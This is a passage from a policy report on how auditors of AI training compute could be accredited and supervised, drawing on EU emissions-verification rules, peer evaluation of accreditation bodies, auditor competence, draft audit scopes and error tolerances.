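The study replies that a threshold only has to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which come from a few very wealthy companies, so that regulators can examine them more closely. It doesn't have to measure capability precisely. The AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The alternatives also have problems. Regulators can't test a model's abilities before it exists, and a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on tests.

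This seems right for developers but less so for individual models. To keep the list short, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP. But if Kaplan's figures are correct, that threshold would have missed some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. A rule covering any company that had ever trained a model above 10^26 FLOP might still have included Anthropic, whose largest models may have exceeded it. A verified compute total therefore looks like a reasonable way to decide which companies deserve scrutiny, but it is poor evidence that a particular model is harmless.

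### Where the positions part

The largest disagreement is about how hard a developer would try to deceive. A regulator that compares documents will catch honest mistakes and clumsy lies. Cloud records, or an auditor with access to the cluster, could catch a company that falsifies its report but can't falsify all the evidence behind it. Tamper-resistant chips and neutral data centres make most sense against a state, or against a company prepared to rebuild its own network to cheat. Companies make the compute claims that European law requires, which is a reason to try the simpler methods first.

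Another dispute is over who gets to see confidential material. A regulator or a private auditor might need the parameter count and the training logs. Cloud records show how many chips ran and for how long, without revealing either. The hardware schemes aim to reveal only the result, but they need years of development, whereas officials could start comparing documents now.

Several proposals combine the methods. Lifland would ideally give private auditors government support, and Amodo expects its technology to work alongside audits, whistleblowers and intelligence. Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme of company logs is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. But they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

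Most of these combinations give outsiders access to a developer's machines or records. The positions also differ on who should vouch for those outsiders: the regulator that relies on their work, the parties to a treaty, or a separate accreditation body.

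## Who would vouch for the auditors: national accreditation bodies and peer evaluation

In each EU country, an accreditation body separate from the emissions regulator decides which firms are fit to check emissions reports. The accreditation bodies also evaluate one another.

### One public body per country

Accrediting emissions verifiers is a small part of what national accreditation bodies do. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), accreditation is a formal statement that an organisation meets the standards for a specific kind of checking, such as laboratory testing, inspection or certification. Each member state appoints a single body to make these statements. The body acts with the authority of the state, whether it is a government office or a separate organisation.

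Several of the regulation's rules remove reasons for a national accreditation body to be lenient. The body must be not-for-profit. It may not sell any service that the organisations it accredits sell, and it may not advise them or own shares in them. The people who assess an applicant may not decide on its accreditation. National bodies may not compete with one another, so a firm normally has to apply in the country where it is established. Otherwise a firm that Germany's DAkkS had turned down could apply to a more lenient body in a neighbouring country.

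European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) is the association of these bodies. EA's *MLA Report 2025* (2026) counts about 35,400 accreditations, of which only 287 are for verification and the related work of validation, up from 188 in 2023. The regulation is under revision. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), EA asks the EU to keep the core of the regulation, including the rule that each country has a single accreditation body. EA's members would lose their monopolies without that rule, but the argument that auditors could then choose easier examiners still holds.

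### From application to certificate

Under the European Commission's AVR, a firm that wants to verify emissions from ammonia plants starts by submitting documents to the accreditation body, including its procedures, its criteria for judging staff competence, the results of applying those criteria, and its arrangements for staying impartial. The accreditation body then appoints a team under a lead assessor. At least one member must know the monitoring rules for that type of plant, and at least one must know the relevant national law. Technical experts may join the team under the lead assessor's direction.

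The team reviews the documents and visits the firm's office to go through a sample of its verification files. It also watches some of the firm's staff carry out a real verification, which accreditors call witnessing. EA's (2022) rules for accrediting emissions verifiers specify that assessors observe at the operator's site without interfering. If the team finds faults, the firm has to correct them, and the accreditation body may return to check that it has. The certificate lists the activities the firm may verify and lasts at most five years.

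Assessors can't watch every kind of job, so EA groups activities that require similar knowledge into nine clusters. During each accreditation cycle of up to five years, the accreditation body should witness at least one verification per cluster, and it reads at least one complete file for each activity group. Ammonia production and oil refining share a cluster, so a firm could stay accredited for ammonia for years without an assessor watching it work at an ammonia plant, as long as one had watched it at a refinery.

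Every year the accreditation body visits the firm's office and witnesses more of its work. It can also make an extraordinary assessment at any time. The firm must report significant changes in its status or operation at once, so that the body can judge whether one is needed. Before the certificate expires, the body reassesses the firm.

If a verifier breaks the rules, the accreditation body may suspend its accreditation, withdraw it or reduce its scope. The body must suspend the accreditation or restrict its scope after a serious breach or repeated failures. It must withdraw the accreditation if the verifier doesn't fix the problem that led to a suspension, if the verifier deliberately gave false information or concealed information, or if a top manager or a member of the verification staff is guilty of fraud. The decision takes effect as soon as the body notifies the verifier, which can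 then appeal.

Losing accreditation would ruin a firm that depends on emissions verification, but it might matter much less to a compute auditor. Because there are so few large developers, compute audits could easily be a sideline for a big consultancy or security firm, which would lose one small source of income and some reputation.

### What the accreditor and the regulator tell each other

An accreditation body watches only a sample of a verifier's work, while the competent authority receives every report the verifier signs for plants in its country. The AVR requires them to share information. By 15 November, each verifier tells its accreditation body which operators it will verify, when, and with which staff. By 31 December, the accreditation body sends the competent authorities a work programme that includes the verifications it expects to witness. By 1 June, it reports the results of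 its surveillance, the complaints it received and what it did about them.

Once a year, the authority tells the accreditation body what it learned about the verifier from checking emissions reports and inspecting plants. The accreditation body must treat any evidence that a verifier broke the rules as a complaint. Operators and other interested parties can also complain. Within three months, the body must hear the verifier, decide whether the complaint is valid, take action and reply. It also keeps a public database of the verifiers it has accredited, including any sanctions against them.

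For compute, the exchange could be simpler, because the Commission's AI Office alone would presumably receive the audited claims for the whole EU. It could also be very useful, because the AI Office would see figures from many developers side by side. It would notice if one auditor's clients kept reporting totals just under 10^25 FLOP, which an accreditation body that witnessed one audit a year would probably miss.

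The three-month limit is rather long. A large training run can finish in less time, so a complaint about an auditor's review of a planned run might still be open when the run ends.

### Accreditation bodies examining one another

Every national accreditation body must regularly undergo peer evaluation, which EA organises. A team drawn from other countries' accreditation bodies reads the body's documents, visits its office and goes along on some of its assessments. For example, evaluators might accompany DAkkS assessors as they observe a verifier at an ammonia plant. A small task force then studies the team's report, and a council of EA members takes the final decision. The Commission attends the council's meetings but has no vote.

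Once an accreditation body has passed peer evaluation, every member state must accept the verifiers it accredits. The AVR also allows this mutual recognition to begin earlier, when EA has started evaluating the body and has not found it breaking the rules.

Peer evaluations find faults but rarely lead to suspension. EA carried out 85 between 2021 and 2025, and its figures show one suspension, in 2021. The 17 evaluations in 2025 found 106 non-conformities, about six each, but all 13 of the council's decisions that year left the body concerned in the agreement. Croatia's accreditation body had a follow-up evaluation in 2025, and EA kept it in the agreement in May 2026.

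This record could mean that bodies correct their faults in time, or that evaluators are reluctant to punish colleagues who may evaluate them next. The report gives only totals, so an outsider can't tell which bodies had the most faults or whether any faults concerned emissions. Suspension is also a blunt penalty, since it casts doubt on every firm the body has accredited. My reading would be different if EA published the findings for each body, and a compute scheme could reasonably require that.

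National bodies seem readier to act against the organisations they accredit:

- Ireland's accreditation body suspended the National Standards Authority of Ireland from some certification work in July 2023, after an audit the month before. Oireachtas (2023), a record from the Irish parliament, describes the case. The suspended organisation was itself a state agency.
- In Greece, the accreditation body suspended a certifier of organic products for six months in August 2025, two weeks after an emergency inspection, according to Parapolitika.
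- Belgium's public list, kept by the economics ministry, FPS Economy, shows that the accreditation office withdrew a medical laboratory's accreditation in July 2025. Many of the entries around it are voluntary.

None of these cases involved an emissions verifier. They are decent evidence that accreditation bodies will use their powers, even against a state agency, but they don't show how often the bodies use those powers against verifiers.

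### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the European model when it left the EU. Its version of the AVR, in the chapter *Requirements concerning accreditation bodies for the accreditation of ETS verifiers*, still has the national accreditation body, UKAS, accredit verifiers, but no longer requires it to belong to EA. Accredia's *The impact of Brexit on the EA Multilateral Agreement* (2019) noted that UKAS would no longer meet EA's membership criteria after Brexit. UKAS has nevertheless stayed in the agreement, and the council confirmed its status in 2025.

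Accreditation bodies that pass the same peer evaluation don't all have the same legal rights. According to European co-operation for Accreditation (EA), the duty to accept certificates covers only those from accreditation bodies in the European Economic Area and in countries that have a suitable agreement with the EU. A compute auditor in London accredited by UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, might be as competent as one in Berlin, but the AI Office might still be free to reject its report.

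The United States has no single national accreditation body. It has several private accreditors, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board and A2LA, and public agencies decide whether to rely on them. Sometimes an agency accredits auditors itself, as the California Air Resources Board does for the verifiers who check greenhouse gas reports under state rules. If California did the same for compute, one regulator would both accredit the auditors and use their reports. The nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose would be closer to the European arrangement, but it would have no peers in other states to evaluate it.

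### Few audits to watch, and few people to watch them

Witnessing works for emissions because there are thousands of plants. Suppose twelve developers each need one compute audit a year and six firms share the work equally. Each firm would carry out two audits a year, so if accreditation bodies witnessed one audit per firm each year, they would observe half of all compute audits.

That would be unusually thorough supervision. But every developer whose audit the accreditation body witnessed would have to admit a second group of outsiders, who might see the same chip logs and parameter counts as the auditor. Although accreditation bodies have a legal duty to protect confidential information, a developer nervous about one firm reading its training records would be unlikely to welcome a second organisation.

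If the six firms were based in six countries, six accreditation bodies would each need an assessor who understood training runs, just to watch about one audit a year. Regulation 765/2008 lets a country rely on another country's accreditation body, and lets a firm apply abroad if its home body doesn't cover a task. One or two national bodies could therefore specialise in compute and accredit auditors from the whole EU.

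Specialisation would make peer evaluation harder, because the evaluators work for other accreditation bodies, most of which would have had no reason to learn the subject. In its newest field, biobanks (which store biological samples for research), EA planned to launch mutual recognition only after at least two accreditation bodies had passed peer evaluation. Two bodies might formally be enough for compute too, but they would largely be evaluating each other.

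Peer evaluators for verification are already scarce. At the end of 2025, EA had 0.56 of them for each of the 27 signatories to its verification agreement, or about 15 people. The ratio for testing was 2.69. EA lists the verification ratio among its most critical, and peer evaluations for compute auditing would presumably draw on the same people.

An assessor needs fairly specific knowledge of chips. Suppose a developer trained a model in 8-bit format, using 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and the auditor wrongly applied the chip's peak speed for 16-bit format. That speed is half as high, so the audited total would be 0.8 × 10^25, which is below the European threshold. An assessor who understood auditing but not chips might miss the error, because the auditor could have followed every procedure and documented every step.

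For emissions, the AVR requires a team with at least one member who knows the subject, and the same rule would probably work for compute. One good technical expert could spot the wrong peak speed in minutes. But accreditation bodies would have to find such experts, and their recent contact with AI has been of a different kind. In October 2025, EA held two workshops for its members, each with 170 or more participants, mainly on how accreditation bodies and the firms they accredit could use AI in their own work.

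The AI Office is more likely than a national accreditation body to employ people who understand training runs. But the AVR requires an accreditation body's structure and tasks to be clearly separate from the competent authority's, so a scheme that copied this rule could not let the AI Office accredit auditors. I think the separation is still worthwhile, because a regulator that had chosen the auditors itself might be slow to admit that one of them was bad. The AI Office could still tell the accreditation body about errors it found in audited claims.

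### Extending an accreditation to a new task

The EU recently had to find verifiers for another new scheme, its carbon border levy, which puts a price on the emissions from making certain imported goods. From 2026, an accredited verifier must check those emissions if the importer wants to declare actual values. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2551* (2025) builds on existing accreditations.

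A verifier accredited under the ETS for a type of plant may apply to extend its accreditation to the corresponding group under the levy. The accreditation body has to take the existing accreditation into account, but it still assesses the firm. Accreditation bodies that have already passed peer evaluation under the AVR are automatically exempt from a new one for up to four years. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives consistency and less paperwork as the reasons.

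EA objects to a different shortcut in some other EU laws, by which accreditation under one law automatically counts under another. EA points out that nobody has assessed a firm accredited this way against the second law's requirements. The new task does not appear on the firm's certificate, and the accreditation body will not monitor how the firm performs it. The border levy mostly avoids this problem by making the verifier apply.

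The case for extending emissions accreditations to compute in the same way is weaker, because nothing on the AVR's list of activities resembles training an AI model. A steel plant in Turkey works much like one in Germany, so most of what a verifier knows about one applies to the other. For an experienced emissions verifier moving into compute, the accreditation body could reasonably spend less time on record-keeping, data sampling methods and impartiality safeguards, which the firm could bring with it, but would have to assess its knowledge of chips and training from scratch. EA already requires witnessing when a verifier extends its accreditation into a new cluster, and compute would plainly be one.

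The levy's treatment of foreign firms is easier to copy. Under the AVR, only a firm established in a member state can apply for accreditation. Under the levy, a firm from outside the EU may apply to any national body that offers the service, and EA publishes a directory, *National Accreditation Bodies that intend to offer accreditation of verifiers*, to help such firms find one. Since many of the largest AI developers are American, a European scheme would probably benefit from having American auditors as well.

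### Accrediting the first compute auditors

In a new scheme, a firm can't get clients until it is accredited, and the accreditation body can't watch it work until it has a client.

EA allows an accreditation body to accredit an emissions verifier that has no clients yet, after an office assessment that includes a check of its staff's competence. The verifier must then give notice of all its verifications, early enough for assessors to attend the first one, or one of the first, in each cluster. If an attended verification goes badly, the body may suspend or withdraw the accreditation. A verifier that never uses part of its accreditation normally loses that part at the next reassessment, unless it can show in some other way that it has kept up its skills.

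An office assessment alone would be weak evidence of competence in auditing compute, because applicants would have no past compute audits to inspect. The accreditation body could add a trial audit. It could take the records of an old training run, perhaps from a university or a public supercomputer, and plant errors in them, such as a missing week of logs, a wrong peak speed or a fine-tuning job under a misleading name. Every applicant would audit the same records. This resembles proficiency testing, in which laboratories all measure the same sample and compare results. The method suits compute well because the organisers would know the right answer.

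Firms that passed could receive a limited accreditation, perhaps for training runs on a single rented cluster. New emissions verifiers can begin with simple gas-fired plants, and the nearest equivalent for compute would be small developers whose rental bills already show they are well below the threshold. Without some limit, a firm's first real audit might cover one of the largest models in the world.

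Assessors should ideally attend that first audit before the firm signs its opinion. The AVR defines a verifier as a firm accredited at the time it issues its report, so a suspension a month later would not obviously cancel a bad report. For the first year or two, the AI Office could also have a second auditor recalculate the figures.

The AVR offers another possible shortcut by allowing a member state to let a national authority other than the accreditation body certify individuals as verifiers. That might appeal to a government that could find a few suitable experts but no suitable firm. It also resembles the British government's preference for certifying AI assurance professionals first, although the British version of the AVR omits this option. But the authority would need to be as credible as a peer-evaluated accreditation body, so someone would still have to learn how to judge a compute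 audit.

This system can be set up before compute auditing is a mature profession. EA started to develop specific rules for accrediting emissions verifiers in 2005, the year the ETS began. UKAS started accreditation in biobanking with a pilot programme and granted its first accreditation there before it sought European recognition for the work.

Full mutual recognition takes much longer. For example, the international standard for biobanks dates from 2018. EA had trained evaluators by 2023, its members put the agreement into effect in May 2025, and it planned the launch for October 2026. Compute has no equivalent standard yet. Once it does, a scheme could save some time by copying the AVR's rule that recognition may begin while a peer evaluation is under way.

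## What a compute auditor would have to know

An accreditation body needs a description of competent work before it can test whether a firm is competent. Nobody has written one for compute audits. For emissions, Articles 35 to 40 of the European Commission's AVR set out who does what in a verification, what each person has to know, and how the firm must check that they know it.

### Who does what in a verification

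At the ammonia plant in Germany, a lead auditor is in charge of the audit. The lead auditor decides where the emissions report is most likely to be wrong, plans the checks, conducts the site visit and is responsible for the result. Auditors under the lead auditor trace the reported figures back to meters, invoices and laboratory results. If the team doesn't understand something, such as an unusual gas analyser, it can call in a technical expert, who advises on that one subject under the lead auditor's direction. One person may do the whole audit if they meet all the requirements.

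Before the firm issues its report, an independent reviewer who took no part in the work checks the draft and its supporting file for missing or contradictory information. The reviewer must be qualified to lead such a verification, so even the smallest verifier needs access to two people qualified as lead auditors. The European Commission's *The Accreditation and Verification Regulation* (2012), a guidance note on competence, adds that the reviewer must have enough authority to reject the draft as unsound.

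An emissions auditor must know the law, including the monitoring rules and the national legislation of the country where the plant is. The auditor must also have knowledge and experience of data auditing and of how plants in that sector monitor and report their emissions. The technical expert needs deep knowledge of one subject but only a sufficient understanding of the law and of auditing.

The AVR requires a lead auditor to have all the competence required of an auditor, including sector knowledge. A similar rule for compute would exclude the obvious option of having an experienced financial auditor lead and a hired chip engineer supply the technical understanding. Such a rule seems right because the lead auditor decides which figures to test, and someone who doesn't know how a training run can go wrong would probably choose badly.

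A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to assess a particular issue must ask a technical expert for help, but Article 40 doesn't require a different expert from the one who advised the team. This gap would matter more for compute than it does for emissions, because in a small field the team and the reviewer might consult the same person, and the reviewer would then repeat any mistake that person had made. A compute scheme could require the reviewer to consult a different expert.

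### Risk, sampling and controls

Data auditing is the part of the job that changes least between industries. It starts with a risk analysis. Some figures are prone to error in themselves, which the AVR calls inherent risk. The company's own checks may fail to catch an error (control risk), and so may the verifier (detection risk). The verifier has little control over the first two risks, so it has to test more where they are high.

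The software that manages the cluster might record a training run's start and end times automatically, while an engineer works out the utilisation in a spreadsheet. A sensible auditor would spend far more time checking the spreadsheet. When verifiers decide how much data to sample, EA tells them to consider, among other factors, how often people have to handle the data.

Auditors also have to judge whether records are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that checked thousands of public web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the page. In 74 cases the company's tool had stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A digital signature on such a record would be valid, but the record would be evidence about only part of the page. Similarly, an honest developer might export its cluster's job history with a tool that stops after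 a million rows, and the auditor would receive a genuine file with the last three weeks of training missing.

### The firm writes its own criteria

Under the AVR, each verifier writes its own competence criteria, some for everyone involved in verification and others for each role within each type of activity. The criteria must cover the knowledge listed in the regulation, but the regulation doesn't require a degree, an exam or a minimum number of years of experience. The verifier then trains its staff, evaluates them against the criteria and records the results. Anyone who doesn't meet the criteria gets more training or supervised work until they do.

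Part of this evaluation has to happen on the job. A competent evaluator accompanies auditors and lead auditors to a plant and watches them work. The evaluator may be a colleague, according to the European Commission's *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies* (2026), which explains the nearly identical rules for the EU's carbon border levy. Under the guidance, firms should combine several methods, such as tests, mentoring and observation.

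EA's rules for accrediting emissions verifiers add some detail but no minimum education or experience. Under these rules, qualifications, experience and training are useful prerequisites but don't prove competence by themselves. The evaluator must be at least as competent as a lead auditor. The firm must review everyone's performance every year and observe people on site at least once every three years. If someone is competent in only part of an activity, the firm should record the restriction and any support they need.

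A firm that sets its own competence criteria and assesses its own staff against them has a reason to be lenient. The accreditation body is the main safeguard, because it reads the criteria and the results and watches some of the staff at work. The firm can also draw on the European Commission's guidance note, which lists examples of what auditors should know for each type of plant. A compute auditor writing its first criteria would have no such list, and an accreditation body would have nothing to compare the criteria with.

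### Why a certificate covers only some activities

Annex I of the AVR divides the scheme into 16 activity groups, and a verifier may issue reports only for the groups on its certificate. For example, Swedac's *Scope of accreditation* (2025) for the Swedish research institute RISE includes group 1a, which covers plants that burn standard commercial fuels.

To verify a group 1a plant, the auditor mainly checks how much gas or oil the plant burned and whether the operator multiplied that amount by the right emission factor.

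An aluminium smelter, in group 5, also emits perfluorocarbons. These gases form when the electrical process in a smelting cell is briefly disturbed, and a tonne of the most common one warms the climate as much as several thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide. They don't appear on fuel invoices. The operator estimates them from the frequency and length of the disturbances or from the excess voltage, so the auditor has to understand the cells' electrical records. Someone with ten years' experience at gas-fired plants could check every invoice at the smelter correctly and still miss a large part of its emissions.

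Nitric acid plants, in group 9, emit nitrous oxide, another powerful greenhouse gas. Instruments measure it continuously in the flue gas, and the plant usually destroys most of it before it escapes. The auditor needs to know what happens to the reported figure while the destruction unit is out of service.

The details in these examples aren't especially difficult, but an outsider wouldn't know to look for them. The European Commission gives much the same reason for dividing the border levy into separate scopes: a verifier has to understand the technical processes at a plant and where the monitoring of each product begins and ends.

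Adding a scope to an accreditation can be quick when the new work is close to the old. The Czech accreditation body, ČIA, expects in its *Informacni dopis EU ETS 2* (2025) to spend at least 12 hours assessing an accredited emissions verifier that wants to add group 1c, which covers fuel for buildings, road transport and some further industry. Auditing compute would be much further from an emissions verifier's existing expertise.

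### A draft list of knowledge for compute

None of these sources covers what a compute auditor should know. The following list is new, but it keeps the AVR's division into law, data auditing and technical monitoring, and bases the technical part on what a training run involves.

The legal part would be short. An auditor would need to know the AI Act's articles on thresholds, notification and documentation, the corresponding state laws for American developers, and whatever counting rules a regulator eventually adopts. The data auditing part could come from the AVR almost unchanged. The technical part has four subjects.

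An auditor would first have to know accelerators and number formats well enough to identify the chip, find out which format the run used for which operations, and read a datasheet correctly. The headline figure for Nvidia's H100 in 16-bit format is nearly 2 × 10^15 operations per second, but according to a footnote, this assumes sparsity, a feature that skips half the multiplications when enough of the model's parameters are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the relevant peak is about half as high, and an auditor who missed the footnote would roughly double the compute figure.

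Utilisation is even easier to misread, because the word has two meanings. In the hardware formula, it is the share of the chip's peak speed that the run achieved. In Nvidia's standard monitoring tool, "GPU utilisation" is the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, and it can be close to 100% throughout a run that achieves 35% of peak speed. Suppose 10,000 H100s trained a model for 30 days at 35% of peak speed, which takes about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the monitoring tool showed 98% and an auditor used that figure instead, they would get 2.5 × 10^25 and wrongly accuse the developer of crossing the European threshold.

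Auditors would also have to know how to read the records of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to the chips and logs when each job started and stopped. Some schedulers' reports count servers, each of which typically holds eight chips. A job that crashes and restarts may repeat several hours of training. Billing records can include time when the chips were idle, since a customer who reserves chips usually pays for them whether or not they are busy.

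Finally, an auditor has to know how developers train models, in enough detail to tell which jobs changed the final model and which only tested it. This knowledge will go out of date faster than the rest.

### Four possible scopes

Following the logic of Annex I, a compute scheme should create a separate scope wherever a good auditor from the neighbouring scope would make a serious mistake. Four seem worth separating:

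| Draft scope | Error a general auditor would miss |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of dense models | Confusing the operations the model needed with those the chips performed |
| Pre-training of sparse models | Leaving out the layers that every token uses |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Counting the learning but not the answers the model generated to learn from |
| Runs spread over several sites or providers | Treating a continued run as a new one |

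The formula for dense models counts six operations per parameter, two of them for the forward calculation. To save memory, many developers discard the intermediate results of the forward calculation and recompute them when the backward calculation needs them. If they repeat the whole forward calculation, the chips perform eight operations per parameter instead of six. A model with a total of 0.8 × 10^25 operations by the formula would then have taken almost 1.1 × 10^25 on the hardware. A general auditor who saw both totals would look for a false record, whereas a specialist would first ask about recomputation and then check the counting rules to see which total the law requires.

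To calculate the training compute of a sparse model, such as the mixture-of-experts models described earlier, an auditor needs to count the parameters that are active for each token. Suppose a model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion sit in shared layers that process every token and the other 1.55 trillion belong to 256 experts. If the model sends each token to 8 experts, the active count is the 50 billion shared parameters plus 8/256 of the rest, or about 98 billion. With 20 trillion training tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who instead took 8/256 of all 1.6 trillion parameters would count only 50 billion as active and get 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the developer had described the model accurately.

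In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the model learns from the scores. Imagine a dense model with 100 billion parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens of answers. The developer discards three quarters of them, perhaps because the model got those problems right every time and had nothing to learn from them. Learning from the remaining 2.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^24 operations at six per parameter. Generating all the answers takes about 2 × 10^24, even at only two per parameter. An auditor who looked for tokens in the training job's log would find the smaller of these two amounts and miss the larger one, which might have run on different machines under a name that suggests customer service. (Whether the law counts those operations is a separate question, but the auditor has to know that they exist.)

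The last scope is for developers that move a run between clusters by copying a checkpoint, a file that stores the model at a particular point in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP on one cloud company's chips, then uses the same amount again on another company's chips. Each company's invoices match its own logs, so an auditor who reconciled only the second set would find nothing wrong. The auditor would have to notice that the second run began at training step 400,000 rather than at zero, which suggests earlier training.

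These scopes would work differently from those in Annex I. Almost every large language model now goes through both pre-training and post-training, so a firm with only one scope could rarely complete an audit alone. The scopes would be more useful for deciding whom a firm must put on the team, and for showing a developer or regulator what the accreditation body has tested.

They would also need frequent revision. The European Commission can amend Annex I when the EU adds an activity to the scheme, as it did in 2024 with group 1c, but a new training method might become standard within a year. Group 99 of the AVR partly addresses this problem. It covers any activity that a member state adds to the scheme on its own initiative, and the certificate has to specify that activity in detail. A similar group for compute would let an accreditation body assess a firm on a new method without waiting for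 new legislation.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 covers

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 already sets requirements for firms that audit AI companies and certify them against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and a government might consider using it for compute auditors. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and adds AI-specific requirements, including some for auditors' competence. Ghanem and Al-Bander find that it regulates certifiers' impartiality but doesn't address whether anyone could have tampered with the evidence.

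The larger limitation is that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover a company's procedures, not its compute totals. The standard calls for a company to document the computing resources its AI systems use, so a certifier may well check that the documentation exists. But a certifier could be fully competent under ISO/IEC 42006 without knowing the difference between total and active parameters.

EA describes the emissions verifier's job as closer to a data audit than to an audit of management systems. The general standard for this work is ISO/IEC 17029, which covers bodies that check whether claims are true. The European Commission explains that this standard doesn't specifically refer to emissions, so verifiers must also follow ISO 14065, which applies the general standard to environmental information. Legislation must still define exactly what a verifier checks.

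A compute scheme could adopt ISO/IEC 17029 unchanged, but it would need its own version of ISO 14065 and its own monitoring rules. ISO/IEC 42006 replaces neither, though it may be a good source of wording on what auditors should know about AI in general.

### Degrees, exams and observed work

A government starting from scratch might prefer fixed qualifications, such as a computer science degree, five years' experience and a written exam. These are easy to check and the same for everyone, and an audit firm can't lower them so that its own staff qualify. They would also give developers some assurance about the unfamiliar auditors who would read their training logs.

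No existing qualification matches the job. A computer science graduate may never have seen a scheduler log from a large cluster, and an engineer who has run such a cluster for years may have no degree. Experience of auditing AI isn't a reliable sign of competence either, because "AI auditing" covers many different things. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI systems interact with other components and their surroundings. Nearly two thirds proposed or described an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals included more than 28 different approaches.

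The British government favours certifying individuals for AI assurance, but emissions verification offers little experience to learn from. The AVR allows such certification, though European Commission guidance notes that no member state had set up a system for it.

Judging auditors by their work suits a field that changes this quickly, but it requires work to observe. An emissions auditor may visit many plants in a season, while a firm of compute auditors might have only two jobs a year. An auditor might wait years to be observed auditing a sparse model trained at two sites, and the firm would have to decide whether to send them before it had seen them do that kind of work.

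Trial audits could fill most of the gap. An accreditation body that tests firms on old training records with planted errors could also use those records to test individuals, with a separate set for each scope. The set for sparse models would include a wrong active parameter count, and the set for post-training would hide the generated answers under a misleading job name. This exam would test whether candidates can find the error rather than whether they can define a floating-point operation. The body would have to write new sets regularly, because candidates would soon tell each other where the errors were.

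A short written entry test on the law and on number formats would still make sense, because it would screen out unprepared people before anyone spent time on a trial audit with them. Requiring a degree, however, would mostly keep out good engineers.

The first evaluators would be harder to find, because EA requires an evaluator to be at least as competent as a lead auditor, and at the start there would be no compute lead auditors. For the first year or two, a firm could pair two people who would not meet the rule alone: an experienced emissions evaluator, who knows how to judge an auditor at work, and an engineer who has run large training jobs and no longer works for a developer.

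## How much error in a compute figure to tolerate

Even a well-trained auditor will rarely get exactly the developer's total, so a scheme has to set in advance how large a difference matters. For emissions, Article 23 of the European Commission's AVR sets two percentage thresholds.

### The 5% and 2% levels

The AVR calls this limit the materiality level and sets it as a share of the emissions the operator reported for the year. The share depends on the plant's size category under the EU's monitoring regulation, 2018/2066:

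| Category | Average annual emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Materiality level |
|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 50,000 | 5% |
| B | More than 50,000, up to 500,000 | 5% |
| C | More than 500,000 | 2% |

For airlines, the level is 2% above 500,000 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year and 5% otherwise.

Large plants face the stricter percentage but can still be wrong by more tonnes. A plant that reports 40,000 tonnes has a materiality level of 2,000 tonnes, while one that reports 5 million has a level of 100,000.

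If the ammonia plant in Germany reports 600,000 tonnes, its materiality level is 12,000 tonnes. Suppose the operator left out a small boiler (7,000 tonnes) and used an outdated emission factor for some of its gas (6,000 tonnes). Neither error is material by itself, but under the AVR the verifier adds errors together, and the total of 13,000 tonnes is above the materiality level.

The operator has to correct every misstatement the verifier points out, however small, and the verifier then judges whether any that remain are material. A small error can still be material, because the definition in Article 3(6) includes any misstatement that could affect how the competent authority treats the report. Article 22 also lets the verifier consider the nature of the error and how it came about, so a deliberate omission of 3,000 tonnes might be material when an accidental one of the same size would not.

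These articles don't specify whether an overstatement may cancel an understatement, but a compute scheme should probably not allow it. A developer that overstates its chip count by 20% and understates its running time by 17% will report almost exactly the right total, but nobody should rely on its records for the next model.

### Uncertainty is not misstatement

No gas meter is perfectly accurate, and the approved monitoring plan specifies how much uncertainty is allowed for each one. The AVR's definition of misstatement excludes this permitted uncertainty. If the plan allows 2.5% for a meter and the true flow was 2% above the reading, the report contains no misstatement. Leaving out a week of lost readings is a misstatement, even if it has the same effect on the total. The verifier must still confirm that the information supporting the claimed uncertainty is valid.

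A compute scheme would need the same distinction between uncertainty and misstatement. An average utilisation figure calculated from periodic measurements is somewhat uncertain no matter how careful the developer is, but a wrong chip count is a misstatement.

If an operator fills a gap in its emissions data with a method that the authority has not approved in time, the verifier must check that the method does not underestimate emissions. For a training log with a missing week, the equivalent would be to assume that the chips ran at their normal rate unless the developer could show that they were idle.

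### How precise compute figures are

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) sets an error tolerance for compute figures. Providers may use any estimation method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this much error partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends. They must document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

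The Commission's 30% margin is six times the AVR's 5% materiality level, but the two figures serve different purposes. The margin describes how inexact an honest estimate may be, so it is closer to the permitted uncertainty of a gas meter. The annex sets no materiality level. An auditor who used the 30% as one would have to accept a report that left out two weeks of a steady ten-week run, because the missing compute would be 25% of the reported figure.

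Erben and colleagues compared hardware and parameter estimates for 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Given that spread, a few pairs probably differed by more than a factor of two, the largest difference earlier work had found.

Developers should be able to estimate compute more accurately than outsiders working from published figures, because they have the logs. Frequent chip failures need not affect the figure much. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but by one estimate this reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Details such as driver settings and how software compiles the calculations also affect the true count, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators allow a margin of error, though they don't propose a size for it.

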